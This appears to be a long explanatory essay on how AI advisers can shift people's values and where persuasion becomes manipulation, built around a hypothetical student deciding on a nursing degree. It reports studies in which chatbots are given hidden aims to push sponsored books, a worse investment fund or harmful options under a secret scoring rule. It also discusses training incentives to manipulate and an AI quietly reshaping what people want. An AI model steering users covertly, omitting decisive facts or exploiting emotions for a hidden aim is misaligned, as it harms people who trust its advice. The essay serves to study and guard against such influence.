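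Acting on a preference can change it as well. After choosing between two things, people tend to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. Kanwal and Tran report that this happens most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain, so a choice should have less effect on someone who has cared about her evenings for years than on someone who has never thought about them.

Over time, a means can become an end. The man who diets for his blood pressure may come to love cooking vegetables. If his doctor then told him the diet did nothing for his blood pressure, Hume would expect him to lose interest in it, but the man might continue because he enjoys the cooking. The American philosopher John Dewey, whom Kanwal and Tran cite, thought that people form their goals as they act and adjust them as they see what happens. An adviser who recommended the diet purely as a means would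 have helped give the man a new final goal.

From the outside, this can look the same as the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with a failing plan because of what they have already put into it. The man could ask himself whether he would take up the diet today if he had never started. He has probably gained a new end if he would do so for the sake of the food, but not if he keeps going only because stopping would waste two years of effort.

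### Choices that facts cannot settle

More information may not help Ana if neither option is better. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) asks what an ideal AI system could do for someone who already reasons well. Such a system has no bias and can draw correct conclusions from any existing data. In an easy choice, that person can rank the options by expected value, and the system makes the ranking faster and more accurate. Villiger thinks two other kinds of choice are different.

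In what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls a hard choice, two options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary on one side would decide the choice, but for options on a par it may not. Villiger's example is someone choosing between becoming a physician to help people and becoming a philosopher to pursue truth. On Chang's account, this person can drift into one career, or she can commit to it by taking a stand on one of its features and so making that feature count for more. She might decide, for instance, that she wants to be someone who takes responsibility for other people's health.

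A chatbot can help her commit by asking questions until she finds such a reason, or by writing one that she recognises and adopts. Villiger thinks a reason the chatbot wrote can still be her own, provided she really endorses it and does not simply do what the chatbot says. But then the conversation has supplied part of what decides her life, possibly without correcting any mistake. Philosophers also disagree about whether parity exists. Some think hard choices are hard because the words people use to compare options are vague, or because the chooser lacks a relevant fact. If she lacks a fact, a well-informed adviser may be what she needs.

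A system that learns from behaviour will have difficulty detecting parity. Someone who commits to tennis over football will keep choosing tennis, just as she would if she had always preferred it. Next time, the system may present the choice as settled when she could still decide either way.

The other kind is a transformative choice, a term from the philosopher L. A. Paul. Her best-known example is having a child. Paul argues that people can't know what being a parent is like until they are one, so they can't judge beforehand how much they would value it. Parenthood may also change what they care about. Someone who loves parties may come to prefer evenings at home, and expected utility theory has no rule for whether she should decide by her present values or her later ones.

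An AI system could collect reports from thousands of parents, but Villiger sees two obstacles to using them to predict how much a woman would value parenthood. First, people have no shared scale of value. If a stranger reports that parenthood was worth 80 to him, she can't interpret that number unless she can match two points on his scale with two on her own, as in converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. Second, the system would still need a generalisation from other people to turn personal data, such as the number of baby videos she watches, into a prediction.

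Villiger concludes that AI does not make rational decisions possible in such cases. This seems too strong as a claim about prediction. He allows that ordinary people can decide rationally with approximate and partly mistaken beliefs. Reports from parents who resembled her beforehand might give her a usable approximation. His point about changing values is harder to answer. Even with a perfect forecast that she would care less about her evenings after a year on the wards, Ana would still have to decide whether to count them at 20 or at 5 today.

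### The value-shift experiment

These arguments show how advice could change someone's values, but not how often it does. Rahman and colleagues looked for a change in values after a single conversation. They recruited 200 American adults, who each read three real dilemmas from Reddit, one at a time. In each dilemma, a person's own interests conflicted with other people's. In one, a man has an offer of a better-paid, more senior job in another city, but his partner likes the city where they live. In another, a 23-year-old who provides most of the care for a younger sibling has signed a lease two hours away.

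After each dilemma, participants wrote at least 30 words of advice to the person facing it, then answered a questionnaire about their own values. They had no help with the first and third dilemmas. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 50 people to talk to ChatGPT, 50 to Claude and 50 to Gemini, while another 50 read a fixed text written by AI. The chatbots' instructions described them as thinking partners and named no values. The researchers also told the chatbots not to advocate any values, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. Every conversation opened with the same request for the main things to consider, and ran for at least five messages or until ten minutes had passed.

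The questionnaire comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. People read short descriptions of a person and rate from 1 to 6 how much that person is like them. The ratings form four groups. Openness to change and self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power, make up personal focus. Conservation, which includes security and tradition, and self-transcendence, which is concern for others and the wider world, make up social focus. Rahman and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating from all her scores, so that the results show what she ranks higher or lower and not how generously she rates everything. They then calculated:

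personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Each group of questions is weighted by the number of questions in it. A score of zero means giving equal importance to personal and social values. All four groups of participants started slightly below zero, on the social side. After the second dilemma, the participants who had talked to a chatbot were above zero, on the personal side.

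| Group | Shift toward personal focus, compared with readers | In standard deviations (d) | Overall change in values since the start, after second dilemma | The same, after third dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Readers of the fixed text | – | – | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Nearly all of the shift came from self-enhancement. Participants rated achievement and power higher, which pushed concern for others down in the ranking even though their ratings for self-transcendence hardly changed. The advice they wrote also shared more words and ideas with the messages the chatbot had sent them than with those it had sent another participant about the same dilemma. But people in the same group did not write detectably more similar advice.

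Participants rated all three chatbots favourably, and their ratings did not predict whose values had shifted. A user's good opinion of her adviser would therefore be a poor indication of whether her own values had shifted.

### How much the experiment shows

The comparison is demanding because people who read the fixed text also saw AI writing under the label "Thinking partner". But that text only restated considerations already in the dilemma, while a chatbot could raise new ones. People in the chatbot groups also spent a median of 3.7 minutes more on the second dilemma, and had to write messages as well as read. The shift could come from which considerations the chatbots raised, from the extra thinking, or from both. Rahman and colleagues suspect that chatbots reflect Western priorities, which favour personal achievement, but the experiment did not test that explanation. It also had no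 group that talked to a human, so a conversation with a person might have had the same effect.

The questionnaire is better at detecting small changes in what people emphasise than at showing what they would give up. To avoid asking anything twice, the researchers split its 57 questions into three sets, each of which matched the full questionnaire well in a trial with 100 other people. Still, only three questions in each set measured self-enhancement, where the main effect appeared. Average scores also differed somewhat between sets, though the researchers varied the order of the sets and corrected for the differences. A larger problem is that someone who has just spent ten minutes on a stranger's promotion may say that ambition is "like me" without being willing to give up an extra evening for it.

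Participants were also advising strangers. This gave everyone the same problem with the same stakes, which would have been impossible with their own dilemmas, but the results may not hold when the choice is personal. Ana has known her parents all her life and may be harder to influence about them. But she might also talk to a chatbot for weeks about a decision of her own, which could give it more influence. The researchers did not score which option participants recommended, so we don't know whether the shift in values changed anyone's advice.

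By the third questionnaire, the chatbot groups no longer differed detectably from the readers, and Rahman and colleagues conclude that the shift was temporary. The last two columns of the table, however, show that the chatbot groups had lost only about 40 percent of their overall change since the start. The gap closed partly because the readers had also drifted toward personal focus, perhaps because everyone had now thought about several similar dilemmas. With 50 people in each group, a modest remaining effect could also have gone unnoticed.

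The third questionnaire came only one task later, in a session that typically lasted under half an hour. Nobody checked again the next day or tested whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect. Some deliberate attempts to change values have had longer-lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues mention a 30-minute intervention whose effects were still detectable after four weeks.

Even a shift in values that fades within an hour can matter if the person makes a decision before it fades. Suppose Ana's chance of a secure income with the degree is 0.5, so that the degree and staying both score 30. If a conversation makes her evenings feel worth 18 instead of 20, the degree scores 32, and she may apply before the feeling passes.

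### Which values should an adviser serve?

If a person's values change, an adviser that promises to serve those values has to decide which version to serve. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the anchoring problem. He imagines a personal AI adviser that keeps one model of the person its user is and another of the person she wants to be, and gives advice meant to bring her closer to the person she wants to be. The adviser can either "drop anchor", keeping to the values she started with, or "chase the horizon", adopting whatever values she expresses now.

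Lang's example is a lapsed vegetarian whose host offers her a meat dish. The adviser reminds her that she wants to be a vegetarian, and she replies that this isn't who she is. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, or she may have changed her mind about meat. She may also still believe that eating it is wrong, and be denying it because the food smells good. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement akrasia, or weakness of will. An adviser that always holds her to her earlier values will hold her to a belief even after she has honestly given it up, while one that always accepts what she says now will give her an excuse whenever she is tempted.

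Lang suggests looking for clues in what the user says and feels. Saying that she "never" held a value suggests an error in the model, while saying that she "no longer" holds it suggests that her values have changed. Feeling that she has betrayed herself suggests weakness of will, while feeling estranged from her old ideal suggests that she has given it up. These clues can mislead. Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery because he has absorbed the belief that it is wrong, but his guilt doesn't show that he should return to that belief. Lang therefore rejects both fixed policies and wants the adviser and user to reason through the matter together.

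The experiment by Rahman and colleagues adds a difficulty. Suppose Ana's adviser updates its model of her at the end of each conversation. If talking to it has temporarily raised her ambition, it will record the higher ambition as hers and base its next advice on a change that it caused. Lang worries about a similar loop, in which a user believes the adviser's description of her because the adviser seems to know her so well, and then grows to fit that description. Asking Ana about her values before the conversation, or again some days later, would make this less likely, though it would not show which answer deserves more weight.

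### Why a change of values may be acceptable

An adviser that never affected anyone's values might not be a good one. Ana might learn from a conversation that her parents would like some evenings to themselves, and come to care less about being there every night. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) distinguishes a change that comes from reconsidering what is important, and that the person would endorse on reflection, from drift caused by outside pressure or manipulation. But a person who reflects afterwards already has the new values, and will tend to approve of them. Ana's approval would be more reassuring if, before the conversation, she would also have accepted this way of changing her mind.

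Human advisers influence values too. A careers adviser who mentions salaries before family gives salaries more emphasis, and Lang points out that there is rarely a way to convey information without any bias. Friends, relatives and advertisers already influence people, often without their consent. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect neutrality from a machine. But friends tend to pull people in different directions, while chatbots from three competing companies moved people in much the same direction. Lang hopes that many separate personal advisers will be less dangerous than a single central one, but that depends on the advisers not sharing the same leaning.

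Another possibility is that nobody's values changed in the experiment. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's lasting values, which usually change over years, from the priorities that are active while she makes a particular judgement. They compare the effect to a magnet that briefly deflects a compass. This is probably the best reading of their results. But a brief shift in priorities could still affect what people choose, because they also cite research in which the priorities active at the moment of choice best predict the decision.

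### What remains of the distinction

Means and ends are still different. Ana can be wrong about whether 70 percent of nursing graduates find permanent work, and the answer doesn't depend on how much she loves her parents. Kanwal and Tran, who stress how changeable preferences are, also cite research showing that people often keep a goal while switching between ways of reaching it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on almost any account, taking suitable means to one's ends is an important part of being rational.

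The evidence undermines the claim that advice only about means will change only a person's beliefs about means. The claim is most plausible when her ends are definite and long held, she has some experience of what she is choosing, and the advice is a specific fact. It is least plausible in a long, open conversation about a choice that is new to her or finely balanced. Whether such influence on her values counts as manipulation depends on the definition used.

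An adviser can help Ana without knowing exactly how much her evenings are worth to her. If her chance of a secure income with the degree is 0.7, a conversation that shifted the value she puts on her evenings from 20 to 15 or 25 would not change what she should do, because the threshold is 40. If the chance is 0.5, the threshold is 20, the value she already gives them, so even a small shift could change what she should do. The adviser could tell her the threshold and let her judge whether her evenings are worth more or less than that. This works only if she can say, at least roughly, what each outcome is worth to her, and Paul doubts that people can do this for an experience they have never had. If two options are on a par in Chang's sense, she can compare them, but comparing their values won't settle which to choose.

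## Where does persuasion become manipulation?

*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as a way to get someone to do something they were not initially inclined to do. Honest information can have the same effect, as when a correct figure led Ana to enrol. Something else must therefore distinguish manipulation, and philosophers disagree about what it is.

### Five versions of Ana's adviser

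Suppose again that the 70 percent chance of a secure income applies only to nursing graduates. This time, suppose only 40 percent of students finish the degree, and the rest keep their old 30 percent chance. If Ana is a typical student, her real chance if she enrolls is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46. The degree then scores 26 and staying scores 30, so by her own values she should stay.

One adviser gives her all of these figures. Another mentions only the 70 percent, which is true, and she enrols expecting the degree to be worth 50.

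A more emotional adviser gives her all the figures, then asks her to picture herself at fifty, still on short contracts and wishing she had applied, before asking for her decision. A calmer one gives her the figures with a list of six things to consider: pay, job security, promotion, the standing of the profession, time with her parents and the strain of studying. Four of the six items are about her career, although the list sounds balanced. If either the imagined regret or the list makes her evenings feel worth 15 instead of 20, the degree scores 31 and she enrols.

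The last adviser earns a commission from the college, tells Ana so, and recommends the degree. In this case only, suppose nearly everyone finishes the degree, so it scores close to 50 and the advice is correct.

### Bypassing reason

On one common view, manipulation bypasses a person's reason, while rational persuasion engages it. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of someone who uses an AI system to make people feel guilty until they donate to a charity. They donate out of guilt, without thinking the decision through.

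Klenk objects that people also accept most testimony without conscious deliberation. A patient who hears his blood group from a nurse believes her, and she has not manipulated him. The definition also misses some manipulation. Peer pressure, charm and selected facts can all work on people whose reasoning is intact. The adviser who mentions only the 70 percent relies on Ana to reason correctly that a 70 percent chance makes the degree worth giving up her evenings.

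Defenders can widen the definition. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) reports the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between influence that bypasses reason and influence that counters it. Influence that counters reason stirs up feelings that a person is aware of but that go against her considered judgement. This covers guilt and some peer pressure, but not selectively presented facts. It also leaves open which feelings count as interference. The paper points out that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account. If Ana really would regret staying at home, that regret is one of the consequences she should consider.

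### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) explain that covertness matters on this view because someone persuaded by an open argument understands how her mind changed and can stand by her new belief, whereas someone who discovers she was manipulated feels "played".

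The definition fits the adviser who leaves out the completion rate, since Ana does not know that anything is missing. But people can also be manipulated by tactics they recognize. Klenk gives an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which an estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies before a viewing. Buyers may know what the agent is doing and still feel at home. Klenk also mentions companies that make subscriptions tiresome to cancel, which can wear down customers who see through the tactic. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) gives guilt trips as another example.

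Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it is open to persuasion, and that if she knows but does not agree, the influence is coercion. This doesn't fit the cookie example very well, because they themselves cite a definition of coercion as leaving a person only one acceptable option, and the buyers can still walk away. Franklin and colleagues retreat to the weaker claim that hidden influence is more likely to be manipulative, which makes secrecy a useful warning sign but not part of the definition.

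The definition also has to specify whether the intended result, the psychological mechanism or the origin of the message is hidden. Klenk notes that if hiding the origin is enough, every unlabelled text from an AI system counts as manipulation. His moral objection is that if an influence stops being manipulation once the target notices it, people may conclude that targets should be more alert, when it would be better to restrain the manipulators.

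### Intended mistakes

Noggle's own account, as Klenk summarises it in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, treats manipulation as trickery, meaning an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms for beliefs, desires or emotions. For example, a belief should fit the evidence, and a fear should be in proportion to the danger. Noggle later redefined manipulation as an attempt to cause a mistake, mainly so that the account would cover manipulation by pressure.

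The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics for getting someone to do what you want, such as drawing their attention to something they fear about the alternative and heightening that fear, or making them doubt their own judgement so that they rely on your advice. Asking Ana to picture her regret at fifty resembles the first tactic. On Noggle's account, it is manipulation if the adviser means to make her dread that regret more than she should, but not if most people who turn down the degree come to regret it and the adviser only wants her to take that seriously.

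Because the account relies on the manipulator's own norms, it can clear a sincere adviser too easily. Suppose he honestly believes that a grown woman should be ashamed to spend every evening with her parents. If he shames Ana out of it, the account implies that he isn't manipulating her, because he is trying to make her feel what he thinks she should feel. A defender of the account could reply that he wrongs her in some other way, such as by bullying her.

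In Klenk's main counterexample, a company lets software test two versions of a web page and automatically keep the one that sells more. The winning version may trick customers, for example by hiding the button that declines an offer, although nobody at the company chose it for that reason. Noggle could say that the company was careless rather than manipulative. But customers would see the same page if a designer had hidden the button on purpose, and they would have much the same complaint.

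### Indifference to reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulators do not need to intend for people to make a mistake, only to be indifferent to whether they show people good reasons. On his account, influence is manipulative if the influencer aims at some effect but does not choose the method in order to reveal reasons. A fraudster who poses as a distressed child to get money from a parent may have no particular wish to deceive and just use whatever works. Klenk compares this indifference to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which is talk by someone who does not care whether it is true.

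Klenk's account also applies to machines without assuming that they have intentions, because it depends on what a feature is for. Klenk counts a "watch next" button on a video site as manipulative if it exists to keep people watching and not to show them a reason to watch.

Klenk's account has trouble with harmless influence. He uses Noggle's example of dressing up for a job interview to show that not everything between rational argument and force is manipulation. Yet candidates usually choose a suit for its effect, so the example seems to count against his own account too. He could answer that the suit reveals a reason to hire them, because it shows that they take the job seriously. That makes "revealing reasons" a very broad idea, and Klenk accepts that it needs more work. He also sees a risk that all generative AI would count as manipulative, which would leave the account unable to separate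 acceptable uses from unacceptable ones.

The adviser on commission is a harder case. It gives Ana correct advice, but perhaps only because it earns money from enrolments. Klenk suggests comparing what a system said with what it would have said if its aim had been to reveal reasons. In Ana's case the two are the same, so the comparison doesn't show whether the adviser is indifferent. Someone would also have to check what it tells a neighbour for whom the degree would be a mistake. If it tells her to enrol too, its advice to Ana was correct only by chance.

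### How the accounts judge the five advisers

| Adviser | Bypasses reason? | Hidden influence? | Intends a mistake? (Noggle) | Indifferent to reasons? (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all the figures | no | no | no | no |
| Gives only the favourable figure | no, Ana reasons from what she has | yes, if the omission is deliberate | yes, if it wants her to overestimate her chances | yes, if it left out the rest to get her to enrol |
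| Evokes future regret | yes, if the feeling overrides her judgement | no, if she can see what it is doing | only if it thinks the regret exaggerated | yes, if it does so only because it works |
| Lists six considerations, four about career | unclear | only if someone intended the imbalance | only if someone intended it to mislead her | depends on why the list leans that way |
| Takes a commission, gives correct advice | no | no | no | yes, if it would recommend the degree to anyone |

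Under all four accounts, the adviser who gives every figure is not manipulating. The table's verdicts are least definite for the list of six considerations, which is also the most realistic case for a chatbot. Rahman and colleagues told their chatbots not to promote any values, but people's stated values still shifted toward achievement after the conversations. If a list leans toward careers because of patterns in the training data, there may be no one whose intentions could settle whether the list is manipulative.

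### When nobody intends to manipulate

As one solution, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes attributing an intention to an AI system based on what its designers or users want, what the product is for, or what effects were foreseeable. Judging by foreseeable effects resembles the legal idea of negligence. The proposal works well for the college's adviser, whose purpose is to fill places, but less well when a system behaves in ways its developer did not expect.

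Carroll and colleagues instead break manipulation down into four dimensions that researchers might measure: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for such incentives by diagramming causes and effects and checking for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the person. If a developer rewards a system for each enrolment, one path goes from the system's messages to how much Ana values her evenings, then to her decision and the reward. A chatbot trained on users' approval has a similar incentive to do whatever makes them approve, which might be using an authoritative tone. An incentive doesn't prove manipulation, since the system may never learn to act on it. A system could also manipulate someone without such an incentive, by imitating its training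 data.

Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system, whether or not it has a mind, if it makes sense to see it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One possible test is to change the situation and see whether the system adapts. Suppose the fees, rather than her evenings, kept Ana from enrolling. If the system then stopped talking about careers and began to play down student debt, it would be acting as though it were planning to get her to enrol. Researchers disagree on how to measure intent, but a definition of manipulation without it would also cover a system that tried a harmful message once, at random, during training.

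*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Asking her is an unreliable way to measure covertness, because she may not know how the system works, and people tend to say yes when a researcher asks whether something influenced them.

Judging *harm* requires a comparison. Comparing Ana with how she was before the conversation would make every change look suspicious, including learning the news. Some researchers instead compare the person with how she would have changed without the system. They then have to decide whether "without" means no adviser or a different one, and whose values determine which changes are harmful. Others avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply that this definition would include a tutoring program that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn.

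### A bad process or a bad outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, distinguish harm caused by the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. They call an AI system's output rationally persuasive if it is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving her relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call it manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to damage the quality or independence of her decision.

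An acceptable process can have a terrible outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who uses good arguments to persuade a person to give a child a nutritious meal, when neither of them can know that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Similarly, Ana might enrol on the basis of complete and accurate figures, and the hospital might close the year she graduates. Conversely, an exaggerated picture of regret might lead her to enrol, and she might love nursing. El-Sayed and colleagues follow philosophers who think the exaggeration would still wrong her to some extent, because it fails to respect her ability to decide for herself, though other considerations can outweigh that wrong.

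Persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite solid evidence about health and shame a client about his body in the same session.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates the question of whether an influence is manipulation from whether it is wrong. It applied several existing methods for detecting manipulative tactics to 1,035 conversations between people and a chatbot, and the results did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. A conversation can therefore contain few recognisable tactics and still change someone's mind considerably, so checking for tactics does not replace measuring changes in belief.

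### Would she agree under better conditions?

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines manipulation entirely by a statement's effects. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move a person away from the choice she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Under these conditions, she has been presented with all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to think, given how difficult the choice is. Tarsney does not assume that she reasons perfectly, because he wants conditions that researchers could at least roughly create. His test for deception is similar but concerns beliefs instead of choices.

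The definition doesn't require intent or secrecy, and Tarsney proposes it as a stricter standard for AI than people usually apply to one another. Buyers tolerate a car advertisement that mentions a safety award but leaves out a more credible award won by a rival. They expect this from advertisers and are roughly as clever as the people who write the advertisements. They may not expect it from an AI system that writes a different message for each of a million customers, and they may not be as clever as that system.

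Tarsney judges a choice by the person's own informed view, not by what is objectively good for her. An objective standard could permit a system to conceal a vaccine's side effects so that people reach the conclusion the evidence supports, or to exaggerate the benefits of exercise so that they become healthier. Under such a standard, developers or regulators would decide what is good for everyone else.

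On this test, the adviser who mentions only the 70 percent manipulates Ana, because she would prefer to stay if she had all the figures. The college's adviser does not manipulate her, whatever its motives. The imagined regret and the list of considerations are manipulative if Ana would still value her evenings at 20 after time to think, but not if she would settle on 15.

Under the definition, whether an influence is manipulative doesn't depend on how it works, so a dishonest adviser can avoid counting as manipulative. If Ana were certain to finish, hiding the completion rate from her would lead her to the right choice, and so would not be manipulative. It could still count as deception under Tarsney's test if it left her with a false belief about how many students finish. An honest adviser can also count as manipulative if people commonly misread the adviser's accurate figures. Tarsney could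 accept this, since he aims to protect people and not to assign blame.

Someone also has to present "all the relevant information" to Ana in some order and with some emphasis. If a list of considerations can shift what she values, a longer list might too. Her considered view would then depend partly on who set up the test. The time required is another obstacle. Tarsney estimates that checking even one model this way would take people thousands of hours.

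### The case against a robust definition

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone will find a definition of manipulation robust enough to build into a very capable AI system. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that the everyday concept depends on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the action back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated him. If Ahmed had pressed it for his own reasons, they would trace it no further than Ahmed, even though everyone's wishes have causes, including upbringing, hunger and earlier conversations. Byrnes thinks that the better an AI system can predict how each message will change a person, the less sense it makes to ask whether the resulting choice was really the person's own.

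He adds that people often call an influence "counsel" or "inspiration" when they approve of it and "manipulation" when they don't. An AI system with a strong goal of its own could likewise gradually change what people want while classifying everything it says as helpful advice.

Byrnes considers several possible solutions. A system could try to leave people's goals as they would have been if it had done nothing. But learning true facts also changes what people want, so this rule would discourage the system from informing them. A system could instead aim for the conclusions a person would reach after long reflection, which is close to Tarsney's idea. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but doubts that such reflection always has a definite result and does not know how to train a system to aim for it.

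He has more sympathy for a system that gives people relevant information but does not care what they end up wanting. But he objects that a good teacher has to care whether the student understands, so she notices confusion and plans how to clear it up. Because beliefs and desires are entangled, planning what a student will believe also affects what the student wants.

This objection is strongest for the tasks Byrnes has in mind, such as explaining unfamiliar ideas about AI to the people responsible for controlling it. It is weaker for Ana's decision. An adviser can care a great deal whether she understands that only 40 percent of students finish, and check by asking her to explain the figure, without caring whether she enrols. Checking can still influence her choice, since explaining the figure takes up her attention. But an error here would be much smaller than a system reshaping what a whole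 society wants.

One commenter on Byrnes's post thinks a robust definition of non-manipulation should exist. The commenter argues that a general intelligence has to divide problems into smaller ones, and that the parts working on them must have some way to avoid hijacking one another, which would be a natural form of non-manipulation. The commenter concedes that the argument doesn't supply the definition. Byrnes replies that human minds don't have such separate parts, and that people keep the larger goal in the background while they work on a smaller one.

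Byrnes explicitly makes no claim about language models. A vague concept of manipulation can be good enough to judge most of what a chatbot tells Ana, just as people can recognise bullying without an exact definition. A vague concept becomes dangerous when a powerful system searches for whatever the definition fails to rule out.

### Disagreements that affect how a system should behave

Some of these disputes make little practical difference. The accounts based on hidden influence, intended mistakes and indifference to reasons, as well as Tarsney's test, all give grounds for objecting to the adviser who leaves out the completion rate. Every adviser has to leave something out, and Jones and Bergen warn that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion when people select facts to support a case. But the completion rate would reverse Ana's decision, so an adviser who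 knows it should tell her without waiting for her to ask.

The dispute about intentions mainly affects who is to blame. A developer who discovers that its chatbot's lists lean toward careers has a reason to correct them, even if nobody intended the bias. If it then does nothing, Klenk's charge of indifference is much easier to make.

Whether manipulation has to be hidden matters more, because if it does, an adviser can make almost any tactic acceptable by announcing it. The cookie example suggests that it doesn't have to be hidden, since an influence can keep working on people who know about it. The college's adviser is right to disclose its commission, but the disclosure would not entitle it to frighten Ana into enrolling.

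The accounts are also unclear about emotions. An adviser that never mentioned regret might leave out something important to Ana. One that mentions it could also ask her to picture herself at fifty, with a good job, wishing she had spent more evenings with her parents while they were alive. Both regrets are possible consequences of her choice, and an adviser that describes only one is selecting evidence, as it would be if it left out a figure.

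Philosophers also disagree about whether a good result or the person's consent can excuse manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues note that many people willingly sign up for persuasion from weight-loss programmes and coaches, and Klenk leaves open whether a health assistant may manipulate users who have agreed to it. Suppose a user asks an AI exercise coach to do whatever it takes to get her running, and its developer must decide whether it may exaggerate how soon she will feel fitter. If she would endorse running after full reflection, the exaggeration wouldn't be manipulative by Tarsney's test, though it would still be deceptive. Under Klenk's account, it would be manipulative if the coach chose the claim only because it works.

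## How can an adviser steer people who think it is helping them?

The college's adviser told Ana about its commission. But in several recent experiments, researchers gave a chatbot a hidden aim and compared the people it advised with people who used an ordinary chatbot, a search page or nothing.

### How far a hidden aim moves choices

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495. A random fifth of the books were secretly "sponsored". Some people used a search page that listed sponsored books at the top, while others talked to one of five leading language models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. In one version, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the others, it was told to persuade people to choose a sponsored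 book.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Average accuracy in identifying the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

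Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. People using the neutral chatbot did not pick sponsored books detectably more often than people using the search page, so the large effect came from the instruction to persuade rather than the chat format.

It is less clear that anyone was worse off. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse than the rest of the catalogue. Participants could also swap their book for a dollar, and between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had created real conviction. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to their book, even though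 books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so they may not have cared much which book they picked.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which investors had to choose a fund and there was a right answer. The experiment had 3,700 participants; 2,300 were investors, and the rest played banks or human advisers. Each investor decided how much to deposit in an index fund in each of six periods, and then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged 2 units on every deposit and 9 percent of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3 percent.

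With a deposit of 100, the first fund leaves (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2 after fees, and the second leaves (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2. With a deposit of 45, the first fund is better, leaving 39.1 against 37.8. The index multiplies both results by the same amount, so the better fund pays more whatever the market does. Investors therefore could not justify choosing the worse fund by their attitude to risk.

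The researchers told each chatbot to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. The table gives the share of investors who picked the better fund:

| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest mentioned | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |
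| Professional financial adviser, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7 percent of investors chose the better fund. The same chatbot could therefore prevent or cause many mistakes, depending on one line in its instructions. This rarely took a long conversation, since investors most often sent only one message.

Being good at the task protected people only partly. Among investors who deposited 67 or more, 87.7 percent chose correctly on their own, but only about 48 percent did when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. These investors knew more about finance on average, though some may have just picked the lower percentage fee, which happened to be right for them. Choosing the worse fund also cost little, about 2 percent of the fund's final value for someone who deposited 100. People may resist bad advice more when a mistake would cost them a year's savings.

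Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary problems about money or emotions, such as buying a fitness tracker or coping with criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as choosing a tracker with an expensive subscription or blaming oneself for everything. People rated the options before and after talking to GPT-4o. The neutral version was instructed to help them. The manipulative version had a hidden scoring rule that gave it 100 points for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good one.

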